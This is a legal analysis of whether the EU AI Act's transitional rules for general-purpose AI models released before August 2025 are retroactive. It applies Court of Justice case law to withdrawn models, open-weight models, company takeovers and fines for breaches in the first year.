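The rules are mostly not retroactive in the sense that matters to an EU court, even though they cover models trained before the Act existed. A developer that trained a language model in 2022 must document that training by August 2027 and, if the model carries systemic risk, assess that risk. The developer might well call this retroactive, because it had no reason in 2022 to keep the records that Article 53 now requires. That objection is partly justified where the records no longer exist, and it also affects how a court should read Article 111(3) in several unusual cases.

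The question arises less often for high-risk systems, because existing ones are exempt until somebody significantly changes them.

### What counts as retroactive in EU law?

A rule is strictly retroactive if it changes the legal effect of something already complete, for example by imposing a new tax on last year's imports. EU law generally bars this. A rule that applies from now on to a situation that began earlier is normally allowed, even if it costs people money.

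The leading case on retroactivity in the strict sense is Racke (98/78), which the Court of Justice decided in 1979. A German wine importer contested a charge under a regulation that took effect shortly before its publication. The Court held that legal certainty generally prevents a measure from taking effect before it is published, unless its purpose requires this and it duly respects people's legitimate expectations. The Court upheld the charge because it offset currency movements and worked only if it applied as soon as they happened.

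The European Court of Justice case *Butterfly Music v Cemed* (1999) concerned how rules apply to the future. Butterfly, an Italian record company, produced a CD of songs the singer Mina recorded between 1958 and 1962. The recordings had entered the public domain at the end of 1992, under Italy's 30-year term of protection. An EU directive then extended protection to 50 years, which revived the expired rights. The Italian law implementing the directive gave companies like Butterfly three months to sell their remaining stock.

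The Court did not consider this retroactive, because sales Butterfly had already made stayed lawful and the new term affected only copies it had not yet sold. Three months was reasonable, partly because delays in passing the Italian law had extended the period to almost a year in practice.

Later judgments use the same distinction. In *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage* (2015), the Court held that a new rule does not apply to situations that have "become definitive under the old law", but does apply to their future effects. In *Land Nordrhein-Westfalen v Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002), a language assistant from Poland had signed a fixed-term contract with a German university before an agreement between the EU and Poland banned discrimination against Polish workers. The Court applied the ban to the rest of the contract. It added that new rules apply to situations from before they took effect only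 if their wording, aims or general scheme clearly requires it.

EU law also protects *legitimate expectations*, which usually arise when an authority has led somebody to rely on something. In Mulder (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted an EU payment to stop selling milk for five years. New quotas based on recent production then left him without one, and the European Court of Justice ruled in his favour. Nobody had made Butterfly a comparable promise, and the Court said in the same case that the principle does not generally protect people from new rules about the future.

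Penalties are subject to a stricter rule. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone for an act that was not an offence when they committed it, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one "applicable at the time". It has no exception like the one in Racke. Although EU law does not formally treat fines on companies as criminal, the Court has applied the underlying principle to competition fines. In Dansk Rørindustri (2005), it let the Commission apply stricter fining guidelines to conduct that predated them, because the legal maximum had not changed and the companies could reasonably have foreseen higher fines. The Court would very probably apply the same principle to fines under the AI Act.

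### Does Article 111(3) change the legal effect of past acts?

Some of what providers of older models must do by August 2027 requires facts that are several years old:

| Duty | What the provider does | Older facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Writes it and keeps it up to date | Training process, data, compute and energy use |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Supplies it | Origin and types of training data |
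| Copyright policy | Adopts it and follows it from then on | Past copying that it cannot undo and has to disclose |
| Public summary | Publishes it | Sources of the training content |
| Systemic-risk assessment | Tests the current model and reduces its risks | Few, though old incident records help |

The provider performs all these duties after the Act's publication. The Act does not make the original release unlawful, and the Commission cannot fine a provider for having released a model in 2024 without a risk assessment. Similarly, a law could require building owners to find out whether a builder used asbestos in 1970 without punishing anyone for the building work.

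Article 111(3) also mainly delays duties rather than creating them. Under the rule in *Moravia Gas Storage*, the duties would probably have applied to older models still on the market from August 2025, when the chapter began to apply. Article 111(3) gave providers two more years to comply, or three years from the Act's publication in July 2024, compared with the three months Butterfly got.

A developer that deleted its crawler logs in 2023 would disagree. It broke no rule at the time, but it can't produce a complete summary in 2027. Unlike the owner of the old building, who can test the walls, the developer can't recover the missing information, because nobody can reliably extract a list of websites from a model's parameters. If the Commission fined the developer for that gap, it would in effect be punishing the deletion.

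The copyright policy raises a similar problem. Article 53, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a policy to "identify and comply with" rightsholders' reservations of rights. If a court applied that to web pages scraped in 2022, the scraping would breach a law passed in 2024. The copying may already have infringed copyright, but the risk of a fine under the AI Act would be new.

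Almost everything in the table is better described as ordinary regulation of the future. The retroactivity objection is right on two narrow points, lost records and past copying, and the Commission deals with most of it by excusing developers from retraining and from supplying unavailable information. That relief is only guidance, but a court could reach the same result through the rule in *Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer*, because Article 111(3) clearly covers older models but does not clearly make the way they were trained unlawful.

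The rules on fines also give developers some protection for past conduct. Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider only if it acted "intentionally or negligently". A developer that deleted logs in 2023 was hardly negligent, because the Act's duties had not yet been enacted. One that deleted them in 2025 has a much weaker excuse, because the Act and its deadlines were already public.

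### Does "necessary steps" mean a result or an effort?

Under Article 111(3), providers must "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by August 2027. This could mean that a provider must have finished its documentation by then, or only that it must have worked hard on it.

The rest of the article gives some support to the effort reading. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, paragraph 1 requires AI components of large EU databases to "be brought into compliance" by their deadline. That wording plainly requires a result, and the legislators used different wording for general-purpose models.

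However, they don't seem to have meant anything by the difference. In the last sentence of recital 177, which Mishcon de Reya prints with the Act, the phrase "necessary steps" also covers the database components. The same phrase appears in Article 111(4), on marking synthetic content. If effort were enough there, a company that tried and failed to mark its generator's images could keep selling the generator anyway. Also, a provider that has not complied has usually left out a necessary step.

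The result reading is therefore stronger. The European Commission also takes this view, writing in its FAQ that these providers "must comply" by the deadline.

The required result depends on the duty. A provider meets the duty to publish a summary only by publishing it. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but not to make the model free of risk. "Necessary steps" also leaves a little room for lost records, since a step that nobody can take can't sensibly be called necessary. The phrase doesn't excuse a provider that could have found the information but didn't start looking until July 2027.

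Starting late is probably not a breach in itself. In another FAQ, the European Commission writes that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models, which suggests that a provider has no obligations until then, though one that starts late risks not finishing in time.

No court has ruled on Article 111(3), and legal scholarship offers limited help so far. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* finds many unclear and contradictory points in the rules. The first scholarly commentary devoted to these rules appeared in April 2026. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The commentary started with Chapter V, which contains Articles 53 and 55 but not Article 111.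 The answers to the four questions below therefore rest mainly on the wording of the Act and the Court's general case law.

### What if the provider withdraws the model before August 2027?

Suppose a developer released a language model through an API in 2024 and switches it off for everyone in the EU in May 2027. Article 111(3) covers models that "have been placed on the market before 2 August 2025". A model is placed on the market only once, and switching it off doesn't undo that. Read literally, the article still requires the developer to write the documentation, publish the summary and assess any systemic risk.

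The developer would reply that these duties are meant for models that people can use. The documentation informs companies that build on the model, and the assessment reduces risks that the model still poses. The European Commission's guidelines describe a model's lifecycle as "its development, market availability, and use", and all three have ended in this case. The Court's case law also supports this view, because a model that nobody can use has no future effects for a new rule to govern.

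The literal reading is also too broad, because it covers models withdrawn before the Act entered into force. For example, OpenAI would have to document several GPT-3 models that it shut down in January 2024, since they had been on the market before August 2025.

The developer's case is weakest on the public summary. According to recital 107, one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. A publisher whose articles were used to train the model may still have a claim after the model is withdrawn, and without the summary it would lose useful evidence. But the publisher can ask a court to order disclosure, and Article 111(3) is not worded clearly enough to impose a duty to report on a withdrawn model.

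The developer therefore has the stronger case, provided that the model has been fully withdrawn from the EU. It hasn't been if the developer still runs it in its own chatbot there, or if business customers there have copies on their own servers. For a model with systemic risk, even use by the developer's own staff in the EU may be enough for the duties to continue.

If the developer brings the model back in 2028, it must comply immediately, because the deadline will have passed. It should keep proof of when it switched the model off. A developer that waits until September 2027 to switch the model off will have missed the deadline, although the Commission would have little reason to pursue it over a model that no longer exists.

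### What if people can still download the model?

If Meta removed Llama 3.1 405B from its website in May 2027, anyone who already had the parameters could keep running the model and, under Meta's licence, pass it on.

Meta could point out that the Act defines making a model available as its "supply" for "distribution or use on the Union market". After May 2027, Meta no longer supplies the model. The copies people have already downloaded resemble the CDs Butterfly had already sold, and the Court did not disturb those sales.

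The comparison is limited because a company that builds a product on Llama in 2028 still needs to know how Meta trained it and what it can do, whereas somebody who bought a CD in 1993 needed nothing more from Butterfly. Others also continue to distribute the model, as Meta's licence allows. Article 111(3) has no exception for models the provider no longer supplies, and the Commission counts use as part of a model's lifecycle. If deleting a download page ended a provider's duties, the provider could escape them without making the model any less available.

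The second reading is stronger here, so Meta would have to comply. The result differs from the one for an API model because a model that thousands of companies still run continues to have effects, whatever its developer has done with its website. I am less confident of this answer than of the previous one.

 The outcome could turn on how much of the model's continued use a court attributes to Meta.

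Meta would only have to do what is still possible. It can test and document the model, publish the summary and warn users about the risks it finds, but it can't add a filter to copies on other people's computers. The developer of an open-source model without systemic risk only needs the copyright policy and the summary, which even a small developer can manage.

Meta would struggle to claim that the duties surprised it, because it released the model on 23 July 2024, eleven days after the Act appeared in the Official Journal. Developers of open models from 2022 or 2023 had less warning, but under *Butterfly Music* that doesn't by itself exempt them from rules that apply going forward.

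### What if the provider no longer exists or has a new owner?

Article 111(3) applies to "providers". If the company that released the model has dissolved and nobody has taken over its business, no provider is left to comply. The duty does not pass to a platform that hosts the model or to companies that use it. A company in liquidation still exists, so it keeps its duties until it is dissolved.

Who holds the developer's duties after a takeover depends on how the buyer structures it. If the buyer acquires the developer's shares, the developer remains the same legal person and keeps its duties. In a merger, the merged company normally takes over all the developer's obligations.

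The rules are harder to apply when a buyer acquires only the model and continues to offer it. The buyer could argue that it is not a provider, because it didn't develop the model and the seller had already placed it on the market. On this reading, the seller would remain the provider of a model it no longer controls, and if the seller then dissolved, nobody would have to comply.

The opposing argument is that a sale should not exempt a model from the rules while customers continue to use it. The Court has rejected a similar way of avoiding liability in competition law. In Skanska (2019), companies had bought members of a Finnish asphalt cartel, dissolved them and carried on their business. The Court held the buyers liable for damages because the business had continued.

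That case involved the concept of an "undertaking", which covers an economic unit whatever its legal form. The AI Act defines a provider as a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", so a court couldn't apply the result directly. The wording favours the buyer, but the case for making the buyer comply is stronger overall, at least if the buyer offers the model under its own name and the seller has gone. Only the buyer can then test the model, update its documentation and respond to incidents. A company that buys the parameters and never offers the model to anyone in the EU should not have to comply.

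A buyer would be wise to require the seller's training records as part of the deal. If the records are already lost, the buyer can disclose and explain the gap, as the original developer could have.

### Can the Commission fine a breach from the first year?

Suppose a developer released a model in September 2025 but didn't publish the summary of its training content until May 2026. The developer would have been in breach for eight months, but the breach would have ended before fines became possible in August 2026.

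Under Article 113, as Eduverse reproduces it, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", the article on fines. The Commission could argue that this exception only delayed its power to impose fines. The duties were already binding, and the developer could read in 2024 how large the fines would be. Article 101 covers a provider that "infringed the relevant provisions" and doesn't exclude infringements from the first year. The five-year limitation period would also leave the Commission plenty of time to act on them.

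The developer has the much stronger case. Article 49 of the Charter limits the penalty to the one "applicable at the time" of the offence, and in May 2026 there was none. Dansk Rørindustri doesn't help the European Commission, because in that case the Commission could already impose fines when the companies broke the rules. The Commission doesn't seem to claim that it can fine earlier breaches either. In its guidelines, it announces fines from August 2026 for providers "who are not fully compliant on that date".

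If a breach continued past 2 August 2026, however, the Commission can fine the developer for the period after that date. For example, if the developer still hasn't published its summary in December, the fine can cover the months since August. The same probably applies to a developer that released a model with systemic risk in November 2025 and has never assessed it. Article 55 requires assessment throughout the model's life, so the breach continues until the developer assesses the model, though the developer might argue that the breach was complete on the day of release.

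It is less clear whether the first year can increase such a fine. The Commission must consider the "duration of the infringement", and on a simple count the breach began in 2025. A 2012 judgment on a cartel that began before the Czech Republic joined the EU suggests a narrower approach. The Court held that EU competition rules did not apply to the period before accession, even though the authority opened its case afterwards. The analogy is imperfect because the AI Act's duties already applied in the first year, although its fines did not. Still, increasing a fine for each month of that year would punish conduct for which no penalty was available. The better view is that the Commission may use the earlier months as evidence that the provider knew about the problem, but should count the duration from August 2026.

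Companies that signed the Code have another argument. The European Commission promised that, during the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that did not fully implement the Code immediately as acting in good faith. That promise is much closer to the assurance in Mulder than anything Butterfly could cite. But it covers only commitments under the Code, and a signatory that published no summary at all could hardly rely on it.

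Even without fines, a provider may still face the private lawsuits that Simmons & Simmons warned about. Article 49 limits punishment, so it would not prevent a court from awarding compensation for a loss in the first year. National law largely determines whether a publisher or competitor can sue over a breach of the AI Act, and the claimant would have to show that the missing document caused the loss.
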